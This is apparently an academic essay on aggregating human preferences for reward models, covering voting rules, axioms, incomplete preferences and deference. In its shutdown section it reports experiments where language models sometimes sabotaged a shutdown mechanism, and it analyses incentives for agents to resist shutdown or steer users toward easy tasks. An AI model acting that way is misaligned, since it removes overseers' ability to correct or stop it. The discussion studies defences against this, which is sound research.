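B may still be the better choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broadly acceptable answers, and they report the standard criticism that this favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Dai and Fleisig cite an argument from political theory that Borda often works well but that key normative decisions might require majority rule. A developer could defend B on such grounds, but not as what most people wanted or as the result of a neutral measurement.

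Taking a majority vote on each comparison before training changes the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority's votes as noise. The 51/49 splits then become 100/0. Training on such labels ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first.

This gives A a much larger advantage than its majority. The labels now record A's narrow win over B the same way as B's unanimous win over C. Because the labels are also perfectly consistent, widening the gaps between the rewards always improves the fit, so the gaps keep growing unless something else in training limits them. The finished model might almost always give A, the answer that 49 people like least.

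Conitzer and colleagues propose to make this step explicit. Developers would ask a small jury, rather than one annotator, to rank the answers to a prompt. They would then combine the rankings with a voting rule they had named in advance and train the reward model on the result. In another version, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, use it to simulate the ratings of a representative population, and combine those. This version needs fewer annotators per prompt, but it depends on how well the model predicts the ratings of people who were never surveyed.

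### Near-duplicate answers

In the 51/49 example, nobody ranks A between B and C, so social choice theorists call B and C clones. B was losing to A until C was added, and then B won. Under other rules, adding a clone can make an option lose. Conitzer and colleagues imagine diners who each vote for one restaurant. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%, until someone lists its two floors as separate options. The Chinese restaurant's support splits into 26% and 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins.

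Clones are rare among restaurants, but many of a language model's answers express the same content in different words. Adding a paraphrase can change the result even though people usually have no strong preference between two paraphrases. Suppose 70 people rank three answers A, B, C and 30 rank them B, C, A. A wins with a Borda score of 140, against 130 for B and 30 for C. Now the developers add a paraphrase of C, and people split evenly between the two versions. A gains 70 points and B gains 100, so B wins by 230 to 210, although nobody has changed their opinion of A or B.

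Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that Procaccia and others proposed in 2025. Each answer in the sample gets a weight equal to the share of possible answers that are closer to it than to any other sampled answer, so answers in a crowded region get small weights. Training then multiplies each comparison's importance by the weights of both answers. If A and B each have a weight of one third and the two versions of C share the remaining third, A is first again, with a weighted Borda score of 0.63 to B's 0.60 (counting a comparison between an answer and itself as half a win).

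The repair is guaranteed to work only if preferences change gradually as answers change, so that people split almost evenly between near-identical answers. The 51/49 example doesn't meet this condition because everyone prefers B to C, and B stays ahead of A even if B and C have only a quarter of the weight each. Developers also have to decide which answers count as close, and two answers that differ by a single "not" may score as very similar on a measure based on wording.

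The Copeland rule picks A in both examples, with or without the extra answer, but clones can affect it too. In a three-way cycle, each answer has one win. If developers add a slightly worse copy of B, A and B each have two wins and C still has one.

### When one formula has to score every answer

The Borda result assumes that each answer can receive any reward. An actual reward model computes rewards from features, using a limited set of adjustable parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version of this problem, which they call linear social choice. A feature vector x describes each answer, and the answer's reward is θ · x, the sum of its features weighted by θ. Each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum of their features, but with their own weights.

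Ge and colleagues test training methods against two main axioms, which are formal conditions on how rewards relate to people's preferences. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers y to z, y gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear reward can produce it, the method returns that ranking.

If rewards are unrestricted, Bradley–Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality, because anyone who prefers y to z gives y more Borda points. It fails majority consistency, as the 51/49 example shows. If rewards must be linear, it can fail both. Ge and colleagues prove this for a broad class of convex loss functions, which measure how badly rewards fit the comparisons.

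An example with one annotator, adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), shows how a fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference. The annotator's weights are (0.5, 1), and the answers are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). She scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she ranks them a, c, b. Suppose the fitted weight vector θ must have length 1. Separating a from the other two answers improves the fit far more than ordering b and c correctly, and the first feature separates a best. The optimal θ therefore points almost entirely along that feature and gives a, b and c rewards of about 1, 0 and −0.09. This ranks b above c, although the only annotator prefers c.

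Without the limit on length, larger weights would get all three comparisons right. But disagreement among annotators creates a similar limit, because a large difference in reward fits very badly with the choices of those who preferred the lower-reward option. Within that limit, training favors the comparisons that matter most for the overall fit, which may not include a unanimous preference.

Counting only majorities does not help. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest violates Pareto optimality for some set of voters. Their alternative fills the group ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the answer with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could put there without reversing any unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms when every annotator's ranking is itself linear. They present it as a theoretical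 result and did not try to outperform existing training methods.

### Losses and data that respect chosen axioms

Overriding unanimity is harder to excuse when the voters are a few principles than when they are a large group of people. Large groups are hardly ever unanimous, so critics can argue that a method that sometimes overrides unanimity does little harm. Hollender and Kraiczy instead treat the principles in Constitutional AI as voters. These written principles guide the comparisons, and three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness will often agree. A method that violates Pareto optimality can then give a higher reward to an answer that is worse on every principle.

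A more flexible reward model does not solve the problem. Violations provably remain possible for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable bounds on the parameters. The proofs use carefully placed answers, so they show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in a large reward model.

Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each comparison as an arrow between two answers in feature space. If the arrows all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, training a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, as long as at least two voters differ. Each voter's loss then depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's weights. If θ ranked a unanimous comparison the wrong way, tilting it towards that comparison without changing its length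 would bring it closer to every voter's weights and reduce each voter's loss, so θ couldn't have been the best fit.

The guarantee fails if the arrows vary in length, even when their directions are uniform. Developers can rescale the arrows to equal length, but covering all directions evenly is much harder with real answers. Majority consistency can fail even in the ideal case, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this property is desirable here. With two groups of voters, it requires the reward to switch entirely from the first group's weights to the second's when the second group's share rises from 49% to 51%. Many people would prefer a compromise that shifts gradually.

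In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) take the data as given and add the axioms to the optimisation as constraints. They add a correction, called slack, to each answer's linear reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. If answers a, b and c have the single feature values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can only rank them in that order or in reverse. Setting the weight to 1 and raising b's reward by 1.001 gives rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2, which produce the ranking b, c, a. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method drops enough of those preferences to break the cycles but keeps every unanimous preference.

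The amount of slack measures how far the rewards must depart from a linear formula to satisfy the axioms. But new answers have no such correction, so developers can deploy only the linear part, which may violate the axioms again. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong. On a real dataset with separate labels for each annotator, the resulting linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than one from ordinary linear Bradley–Terry training. This reduction is useful, but most of the violations remain, so the guarantee for the judged answers does not extend to the deployed model.

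### Choosing a mixture of answers

Another approach, the maximal lottery, assigns probabilities to the answers instead of ranking them. In the symmetric three-way cycle, all Borda scores are equal and any ranking of the three answers would be arbitrary. Peter Fishburn developed the rule in 1984, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects it to AI alignment.

Let M(y, z) = P(y, z) − P(z, y) be the margin by which people prefer y to z. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. In the symmetric cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of one third. Let p(A), p(B) and p(C) be the probabilities that a lottery gives each answer. Its average margin is (p(C) − p(B))/3 against an opponent that always gives A, (p(A) − p(C))/3 against one that always gives B, and (p(B) − p(A))/3 against one that always gives C. For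 a maximal lottery, none of these can be negative, so p(C) ≥ p(B) ≥ p(A) ≥ p(C). All three probabilities are therefore equal, and the only maximal lottery gives each answer with probability one third.

For the 23 voters, the maximal lottery chooses B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11, although C won the Borda count. If one answer beats each of the others in a majority contest, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the 51/49 example, it chooses A every time, so the 49 never get the answer they prefer. If two of A's supporters switched to B, it would choose B every time. Anyone who wants the model's answers to reflect the size of each group needs a different rule.

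Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to the language model itself. It trains the model so that people prefer its answers to those of any rival as often as possible. The model trains by self-play, competing against versions of itself, and learns from a model of people's pairwise preferences rather than from a single reward for each answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) equates Nash learning with maximal lotteries, and RLHF with Borda, when neither method penalizes drifting from the original model. In practice Nash learning does use this penalty, so its mixture also depends on which answers the original model tended to give. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of an answer do not affect a maximal lottery, but approximate copies can.

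### How far the comparison with elections holds

Dai and Fleisig support the use of social choice theory but warn that reward training differs from an election in several ways. An election has a fixed list of candidates and produces a winner. Theorists also often assume that every voter ranks all the candidates. Reward training has to score an unlimited range of answers based on judgements of only a few, and the evaluators may not represent the people who will use the model.

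Some axioms therefore do not carry over. The requirement that the majority's favourite win has no clear meaning if nobody is choosing a single winner. Other axioms need new definitions. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity to cover unseen answers and a whole population of possible voters, and Hollender and Kraiczy's version of Pareto optimality covers comparisons missing from the data. This answers much of the objection. Dai and Fleisig themselves divide preference modelling into two problems, generalising from a set of preferences and combining preferences that conflict, and say that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with the first.

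Dai and Fleisig disagree with Conitzer and colleagues about how pressing the problem of dishonest voting is. Conitzer's group gives the example of an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the system averages the ratings, she can report 0 and pull the result down from 5 to 4, closer to her own view. If it takes the median, the result stays at 6 whatever she reports. Dai and Fleisig consider the problem less pressing when there are very many answers and the outcome is a scoring rule. Their argument is convincing for one annotator among thousands, but less so for an organised group that cares about a single topic.

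Xiao and colleagues raise a more direct challenge. They argue that RLHF works well because, on realistic data, it doesn't violate the axioms it is said to violate. Usually at most one person labels each comparison, so the observed share of labelers who prefer either answer is 0 or 1. If one answer in such a dataset beats all the others, the best-fitting reward model ranks it first. Where several people label a comparison, developers can get the same result by training on the majority's choice.

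This shows that training follows the majorities in the dataset, but when only one person labels a pair, that majority is weak evidence of what the population prefers. In the 51/49 example, if a different, randomly chosen person labels each pair, B always beats C. A beats both B and C with a probability of 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. B beats both A and C with a probability of 49%, and in the remaining 25% of cases the labels form a cycle. The dataset is thus almost twice as likely to make B the overall winner as A, even though a majority of the population prefers A to each alternative.

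In practice, a reward model also learns from many similar prompts, not from one label in isolation. To the extent that it pools their labels, it recovers something like the original 51/49 split and, with it, the Borda ranking. The result of Xiao and colleagues therefore describes well what training does with the labels it receives, but it doesn't settle how one model should serve both the 51 people and the 49.

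Choosing the rule openly may only move the dispute to the choice of rule. The 51 have a reason to argue for majority rule and the 49 for Borda. Conitzer and colleagues do not recommend a particular rule, and they leave open who should have a vote and whether experienced evaluators should count for more. But it helps that people can discuss a rule before they know which prompts will come up and which side they will be on. Developers could also avoid some conflicts by building separate systems for groups that disagree. But this may divide people unnecessarily, it does not work for a government that needs one system for all its citizens, and the separate systems could conflict.

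## The case for leaving some options unranked

A third view is that some pairs of options should stay unranked, rather than being ranked by filling gaps or applying a voting rule. If a user has no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona, an assistant that ranks them is wrong about her preferences, however careful its estimate. On this view, the assistant should act on the preferences she has and recognize when she has none. What it does then may be sensible, but it doesn't satisfy a preference of hers.

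### Why a pair might have no ranking

Philosophers call two options incommensurable if a person has no ranking of them, rather than one they have left unstated. The classic case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang points out that even if the student had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, the choice would still have been hard, because there is no fixed exchange rate between the two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

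Having several values does not by itself make options incommensurable. A traveller who cares about both price and architecture will still prefer a cheap trip to a beautiful city over an expensive trip to an ugly one. Wang therefore treats incommensurability as a relation between options, not between the values behind them.

For an assistant deciding whether to rank such options, it matters little whether they are "on a par", as Ruth Chang holds, or cannot be compared at all. Two other readings would matter more.

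The first reading is that apparent gaps are a kind of vagueness, a position John Broome defends. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. On one common theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it holds under every acceptable way of making its words precise. "Barcelona is better than Lisbon" would then be neither true nor false, while "one of them is better or they are equally good" would be true. The second reading is that one option is better or the two are equal, but people don't know which. Wang calls this a minority position among philosophers and rejects it without arguing against it. If it is correct, a gap is a reason to look for more evidence, but there may be no evidence to find if the gap is real or comes from vagueness.

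### A set of utility functions

Utility functions can still represent preferences that leave some options unranked. Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962, and in 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok developed a version of the theory that uses a set of utility functions instead of one. A person holds x to be at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a value. Two options tie if every function gives them equal values, and they are unranked if one function gives x a higher value and another gives y a higher value. For risky options, the same test applies to expected utilities.

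Two functions are enough for the holiday-maker. Let u₁ give more weight to architecture and u₂ more weight to price. The numbers below are one of many sets that fit her statements. Milan is an option she has not mentioned.

| City | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 10 | 9 |
| Vienna | 6 | 8 |
| Lisbon | 4 | 7 |
| Barcelona | 8 | 3 |
| Milan | 7 | 5 |

Both functions rank Rome above Vienna, Vienna above Lisbon, and Rome above Barcelona, as she said. They give opposite rankings for Barcelona and Vienna and for Barcelona and Lisbon, the two pairs she left open. A discount that raised Lisbon's values to 4.1 and 7.2 would make it better than the original Lisbon trip, but u₁ would still rank Barcelona higher and u₂ would still rank Lisbon higher. The discounted Lisbon trip and Barcelona would therefore remain unranked, as they should after such a small improvement.

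An option is undominated if no other available option is better. Rome is better than every other option, so the assistant books it if it can. Once Rome sells out, Vienna, Barcelona and Milan are undominated, but Lisbon is not, because Vienna is better. If Vienna sells out too, Lisbon also becomes undominated.

Milan shows that "undominated" can be too generous a test. Neither Vienna nor Barcelona beats Milan on both functions, but Milan is not the best city on either function or under any weighted average of the two. Vienna beats it unless u₁ gets more than 75% of the weight, and Barcelona beats it once u₁ gets more than about 67%. A stricter rule keeps only options that come first under at least one function, which leaves Vienna and Barcelona. The stricter rule is better for a traveller who could settle on either way of weighing price against architecture, because Milan would be the wrong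 booking in both cases. The looser rule suits someone who wants a compromise and might dislike a city that does badly on one function.

The functions can be interpreted in several ways. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose model Wang adopts, treat each one as an ordering that the person could permissibly hold, and a gap appears when these orderings disagree. On the vagueness reading, each function can be treated as one acceptable way of making "better" precise. On the ignorance reading, exactly one function is correct. Only on this last reading does it make sense to ask how probable each function is and to rank the cities by their average value. The mathematics is compatible with all three interpretations, so a developer who averages the functions has taken the philosophical position that exactly one is correct, perhaps without noticing.

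### When an assistant should hand back the decision

An assistant that cannot rank two options might let the user decide. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine when an assistant whose only aim is to serve a person would do this. They start from a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others published in 2017 and recast it as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts:

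1. The person has a utility function that the assistant cannot observe, and she may make mistakes when she applies it.
2. Her message is a set of comparisons between options.
3. The assistant updates its estimate of her utility and considers replacing the status quo with a new option. It can make the change, do nothing, or defer to her.
4. If it defers, she either allows the change or switches the assistant off, which keeps the status quo.

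The assistant's payoff is the person's utility from the result. We assume for now that she has a single utility function, and so a complete ranking. Suppose she holds a booking worth 0 to her, and the assistant is considering a change that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2. Making the change is worth 0.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant defers to her and she never errs, she accepts the change when it is worth 3 and refuses it when it is worth −2, so deferring is worth 1.5 on average. In general, choosing the better option in each case is at least as good on average as choosing the same option in every case, so an uncertain assistant never loses by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes.

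Deferring is worth less if the person makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly one time in ten, deferring is worth 1.25, which is still more than any other action here. If she errs more than 40% of the time, the assistant does better by making the change itself. An assistant that is certain the change is worth 3 gets 3 by acting and, at the one-in-ten error rate, only 2.7 by deferring. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed errors, showing that if the person can err and the assistant is certain of her utility, deferring is never its best action.

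A model that stores only its single best estimate behaves as if it were certain, even if the estimate is poor. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, an assistant of this kind never deferred. Three methods that kept a probability distribution over the person's utility, with different degrees of approximation, made broadly similar decisions to one another. Uncertainty is necessary for deference to a fallible person but doesn't guarantee it, as the 40% threshold shows.

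Whether an assistant should defer also depends on the loss from interrupting the person. In the example with no mistakes, deferring gains 1 over the best alternative, so the assistant should ask only if the loss to her from the interruption is less than 1. An assistant with no uncertainty stops deferring as soon as interruptions cause any loss, even if the person never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role should not penalise an assistant for contacting them.

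### Why forced choices make people look irrational

A person with gaps in her preferences can be rational and still appear to make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for someone who has two utility functions and must choose between two options. They assume that she scores each option at wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂, and that the weight w varies a little from one occasion to the next.

Take Barcelona against Lisbon. Barcelona is 4 points better on u₁ and 4 points worse on u₂, so she picks it whenever w is above 0.5. Suppose w averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The threshold is then one standard deviation below the average, and she picks Barcelona about 84% of the time and Lisbon about 16%. If x beats y by d₁ on the first function and by d₂ on the second, and w has mean t and standard deviation τ, the probability that she picks x is approximately

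P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (td₁ + (1 − t)d₂) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. A person with one utility function, tu₁ + (1 − t)u₂, who makes random errors would produce choices of the same form. An observer who assumes a single function will therefore count her Lisbon choices as errors. But she never reverses herself on Rome against Vienna, because Rome wins under every weight.

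This undermines the earlier result about deference. The assistant now sees someone who seems to err, and if it has no uncertainty about her utility, it will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues recover the result by letting her report that she cannot rank two options. Each action then has a payoff for each of her utility functions, and for a person who makes no mistakes, no other action is better than deferring on every one of those functions at once. This guarantee is weaker than the original because deferring and acting alone may still be incomparable.

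Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment procedures flawed from the start, because annotators usually have to pick an answer. The proof supports a narrower conclusion. It depends on the weight varying between occasions. A traveller who always settles such choices by taking the cheaper city would look entirely consistent, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she has a complete ranking. An assistant that keeps track of its uncertainty may also continue to defer to a person whose choices look noisy. The proof does establish that inconsistency in comparison data is weak evidence of carelessness. The formula also suggests a way to check whether carelessness is the cause, since τ|d₁ − d₂| tends to be largest for pairs on which the two functions conflict, while ordinary carelessness should affect all close comparisons alike.

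Developers can also collect better data by letting people choose more than one option. Benavoli and colleagues let a simulated person keep more than one option from a set and fitted two utility functions to 100 such choices. The fitted functions had the right shape, apart from differences in scale that don't affect any choice. The simulated person followed the same choice rule that the method assumed, so the test shows that such data can in principle reveal gaps in a person's ranking, but not how well the method works on real people.

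### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang calls choices between incommensurable options "hard choices" and argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise them. An agent can pursue several objectives by adding them up with weights, but this produces a single score, which cannot leave any two options unranked. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one cost. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

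The other standard method, Pareto optimisation, lists every option that no alternative beats on all objectives. This leaves easy choices open as well as hard ones. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on the list, because the cake does better on one objective. The list also doesn't distinguish gaps in the ranking from ties. Wang compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with one of one apple and seven oranges. Both are on the list whether the consumer finds them equally good or cannot rank them.

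A measure of the system's hesitation also can't show whether two options are incommensurable. If a model gives each option a probability of 50%, it may lack information, or the options may be equally good or incommensurable. A language model can produce text saying that a choice is hard, but in Wang's view it is then predicting what a decision-maker would write, without weighing any objectives of its own.

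Wang draws three consequences for alignment. First, most theories that recognise several values do not give exact weights for them, so there may be no correct weights for developers to find. This differs from moral disagreement or uncertainty, because a panel of experts could agree with full confidence that several weightings are permissible. Second, people may distrust a machine that never finds a choice hard, just as they would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. This is the weakest of the three, as Wang concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software with the same limitation. Third, preference data become unreliable. As with the booking form that accepts only one city, a record of someone's choice does not show whether the person preferred that option all along or, as Wang adds, formed the preference by thinking the choice through.

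Wang argues that adding an "incommensurable" button for annotators would not solve this, because most people cannot reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and trained experts would not be representative. This objection is serious for such a button, but weaker against the approach of Benavoli and colleagues, who infer gaps in a person's ranking from the whole pattern of what they keep and reject, without asking them to name the relation.

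Wang's remedy is an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers it; if every model scores the options equally, it records a tie; and if the models' rankings conflict, it treats the choice as hard. This builds the set of utility functions from the holiday example into an agent. Each model in the ensemble is an ordinary optimiser, so the obstacle is reliance on one weighted sum or on a list drawn up from the raw objectives, rather than optimisation itself.

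The ensemble needs a range of permissible weights, and the outcome can depend on that range. Suppose each model scores cities by wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂ with a different w. Barcelona scores higher than Lisbon if w is above 0.5 and higher than Vienna if w is above about 0.71. If w runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the models differ on how to rank Barcelona and Lisbon, but all of them rank Vienna above Barcelona, a preference the user never stated. A range from 0 to 1 leaves Barcelona unranked against both cities. A developer who doesn't choose exact weights must therefore still choose a range. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept, has not tested it, and gives no method for choosing the range.

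Recognising a hard choice does not resolve it. People can sometimes resolve one by reconsidering their priorities until they have a preference, but Wang argues that no current AI agent can revise its own objectives in a comparable way. Wang leaves open whether agents should have this ability. It might make them more accountable for what they choose, but an agent that can rewrite its objectives may move away from those of its users, and people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves.

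### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and question whether preferences should be the target of alignment at all. In their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values in three stages. They evaluate the options by separate standards such as beauty or helpfulness, then try to combine those evaluations, and then decide. The second stage can fail, and it can give different results in different contexts. A parent may weigh time against money differently at home and at work, and a single utility function for the whole person would erase that difference.

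They also describe what can go wrong if a system ranks options that people have not ranked. An AI adviser that treats certain careers as best will reliably steer users towards them before the users have formed a preference. Over many conversations, the adviser's ranking could become the users' own. An assistant that filled in a preference for Barcelona could then find plenty of later evidence that it was right.

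Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with the norms of its social role, such as the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Wang replies that these norms conflict too. A travel assistant should save its client money and respect her tastes, but the role does not determine how to trade one against the other. The reply is correct in that role norms cannot supply the client's missing ranking of Lisbon and Barcelona, but they can still guide the assistant without one. For example, a plausible norm is that an assistant should ask a client before spending her money on a choice she has left open.

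### Gaps that keep an agent from resisting shutdown

The arguments so far concern gaps in people's preferences. Thornley, who defended agents with gaps against the money pump, also proposes deliberately giving an agent gaps to make it safer. His proposal addresses the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise does its job well. Benavoli and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

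Thornley starts from an impossibility result. An agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The result assumes a standard decision-theoretic framework, and Thornley avoids it by dropping the framework's completeness assumption. His agent ranks all possible histories of the same length against each other but leaves any two histories of different lengths unranked.

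Suppose an assistant can run for one hour or five. If it runs for one hour, it prefers three completed bookings to two, and if it runs for five, it prefers ten to nine, so it has a reason to work well in either case. It leaves three bookings in one hour and ten in five unranked, which means it prefers neither but doesn't treat them as equally good. If it did, it would prefer eleven bookings in five hours to three in one, and would have a reason to keep itself running. Because it leaves them unranked, an eleventh booking doesn't give it that reason.

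The gap matters most when resistance has a price. Say there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button after an hour, and the assistant can give up one booking to reduce that chance to 10%:

| | Bookings if it runs for one hour | Bookings if it runs for five hours | Chance of five hours | Average bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 10 | 50% | 6.5 |
| Interfere | 2 | 9 | 90% | 8.3 |

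An agent that maximises average bookings interferes with the button, but one that compares the options separately at each length leaves it alone, because interfering is worse at both lengths.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the idea from shutdown to any change of task. Suppose a general assistant is designed to be obedient by making its reward depend on the user's current instruction. If it adds up rewards over time, and easy instructions earn more than difficult ones, it has an incentive to talk the user into asking for easy things. They propose instead an assistant with complete preferences only among histories that contain the same sequence of instructions at the same times. It would try to do each task well but have no preference about which task it gets.

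A gap between lengths does not by itself determine how the assistant should compare two gambles over lengths, so the proposal also needs a rule that the assistant should reject an option that is worse at every length. Even with that rule, interference with no downside is still permissible, and an agent that picks arbitrarily among permissible actions might sometimes interfere. It might also neglect easy precautions against shutting down by accident, which most users would want it to take. Such an agent would also be difficult to build. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear method for engineering incomplete preferences at scale, and ordinary reward training produces one number per outcome. They add that narrow tools with fixed time limits may need no gaps, because such tools have no incentive to keep running.

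Benavoli and colleagues prefer a solution that keeps the ranking complete. If obeying the shutdown instruction earns a fixed bonus on top of the value of the task, a long enough series of tasks will outweigh that bonus. A bonus of 100 is too small once disobedience allows eleven more tasks worth 10 each. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because all obedient actions would be equally good. They therefore rank actions by obedience first, and by task value only among equally obedient actions, so no number of tasks can compensate for disobedience.

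The two-step ranking is simpler than Thornley's proposal and easier to check, and it gives a firm answer if the agent can only obey or disobey an instruction it has already received. It is less secure if the agent can influence the instruction. Obeying "keep running" and obeying "shut down" count as equally obedient, so if one ranking covers both cases, the value of the task breaks the tie and the agent has a reason to encourage the first instruction. Leaving options of different lengths unranked, as Thornley proposes, removes that reason. Strict priorities also work badly for rules about uncertain outcomes. As Benavoli and colleagues note, an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive a car, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

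### Acting when the preferences give no answer

Supporters of a complete ranking can still object that an assistant has to do something when Rome sells out, and that booking nothing is also a choice. Defenders of gaps in the ranking can accept this, because a gap limits what the assistant may claim about the user but leaves open several ways to act.

Asking is the natural first step when the user may have a preference she hasn't mentioned. As a rough test based on the earlier calculation, asking is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the burden of interrupting her. She must be able to answer "neither", or the question becomes another forced choice. If she gives that answer, repeating the question is unlikely to help, but the assistant can give her relevant information, such as how much of her budget each trip would use. She may then form a preference, but the assistant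 should be careful not to steer her toward one city by presenting it more attractively.

Unlike asking, deferring gives the user the decision itself and doesn't depend on her having a preference. The assistant removes Lisbon, which Vienna dominates, and leaves her to choose between Vienna and Barcelona for whatever reason she likes. She makes the trade-off herself, which suits choices with serious consequences. Deferring fails when decisions come too fast or too often. Wang notes that a self-driving car that returned every hard choice to the driver would defeat its purpose and could cause accidents.

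Choosing at random takes little time or computation, and over many users it avoids steering everyone the same way. It seems entirely appropriate for choosing between two pleasant holidays. A coin toss seems wrong for Sartre's student, although his options are unranked in the same sense, so the lack of a ranking does not determine whether a random choice is acceptable. Wang also observes that randomising partly releases an agent from accountability, because the result no longer depends on its reasons. The assistant should choose at random only among undominated options, and over a series of choices it must remember what it has turned down to avoid the money pump.

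With a declared default, the user or developer decides in advance what the agent does when the ranking has a gap, such as "take the cheaper undominated trip" or "change nothing without permission". Wang's example of liver transplants shows how this can work for a public decision. Researchers led by Dimitris Bertsimas simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances for each. They discarded the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once chosen, a policy ranks patients automatically whenever an organ arrives. People still make the hard choice, but they make it once, in the open, and with time to deliberate.

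Unlike a random choice, a default biases every unsettled case in the same direction. A rule that always favours the cheaper trip will send many users to Vienna who would have been just as content with Barcelona. For low-stakes choices, this bias is reasonable to accept for the sake of predictability, provided that users can see the rule and change it. For a holiday that costs several hundred euros, asking the user first and using a declared default if she doesn't reply in time is better than either method alone.

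Leaving options unranked changes what an assistant records, even when a default leads it to make the same booking as a complete ranking would. If it books Vienna under a default and stores "prefers Vienna to Barcelona", the next booking will rely on a preference the user never had, and so will any reward model trained on the record. If it stores that the two cities are unranked, along with the rule it used to choose, the user can change the rule later without having to correct a false account of what she wants.

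## What a group can decide when its members' rankings have gaps

A gap in one member's ranking may not affect the group's decision. If ten friends each vote for one city and eight have already chosen Rome, they can book it without waiting for the other two. In a closer vote, the group needs to know whether the missing comparisons could still change the result.

### Possible and necessary winners

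In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, Konczak and Lang (2005) apply the voting rule to every possible way of filling the gaps in the members' rankings. An option is a possible winner if it wins in at least one of these completions, and a necessary winner if it wins in all of them.

Suppose three voters use the Borda count to choose between a, b and c. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them b, a, c. Voter 3 says only that b beats c, which leaves three completions without ties:

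| Voter 3's completion | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 5 | 4 | 0 | a |
| b, a, c | 4 | 5 | 0 | b |
| b, c, a | 3 | 5 | 1 | b |

Both a and b are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. If voter 3 adds that they prefer b to a, only the last two completions remain, and b wins under both. The group can then choose b without knowing how voter 3 compares a with c.

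Konczak and Lang consider their method better suited to gaps in what we know about voters than to gaps in the voters' own preferences. *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (Pini, Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2010) also uses possible and necessary winners to deal with missing information. If there is no necessary winner because voter 3 truly has no preference between a and b, further questions won't settle the vote, so the group needs a tie-break or a default.

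### Choosing the next question

In the example, the best question for voter 3 is whether she prefers a or b. If she says b, then b is a necessary winner. If she says a, her ranking must be a, b, c, and a wins. Asking her to compare a with c is less useful, because if she says a, both a and b could still win. An assistant collecting votes should therefore ask about options that can still win, and prefer questions that reduce the number of possible winners whatever the answer.

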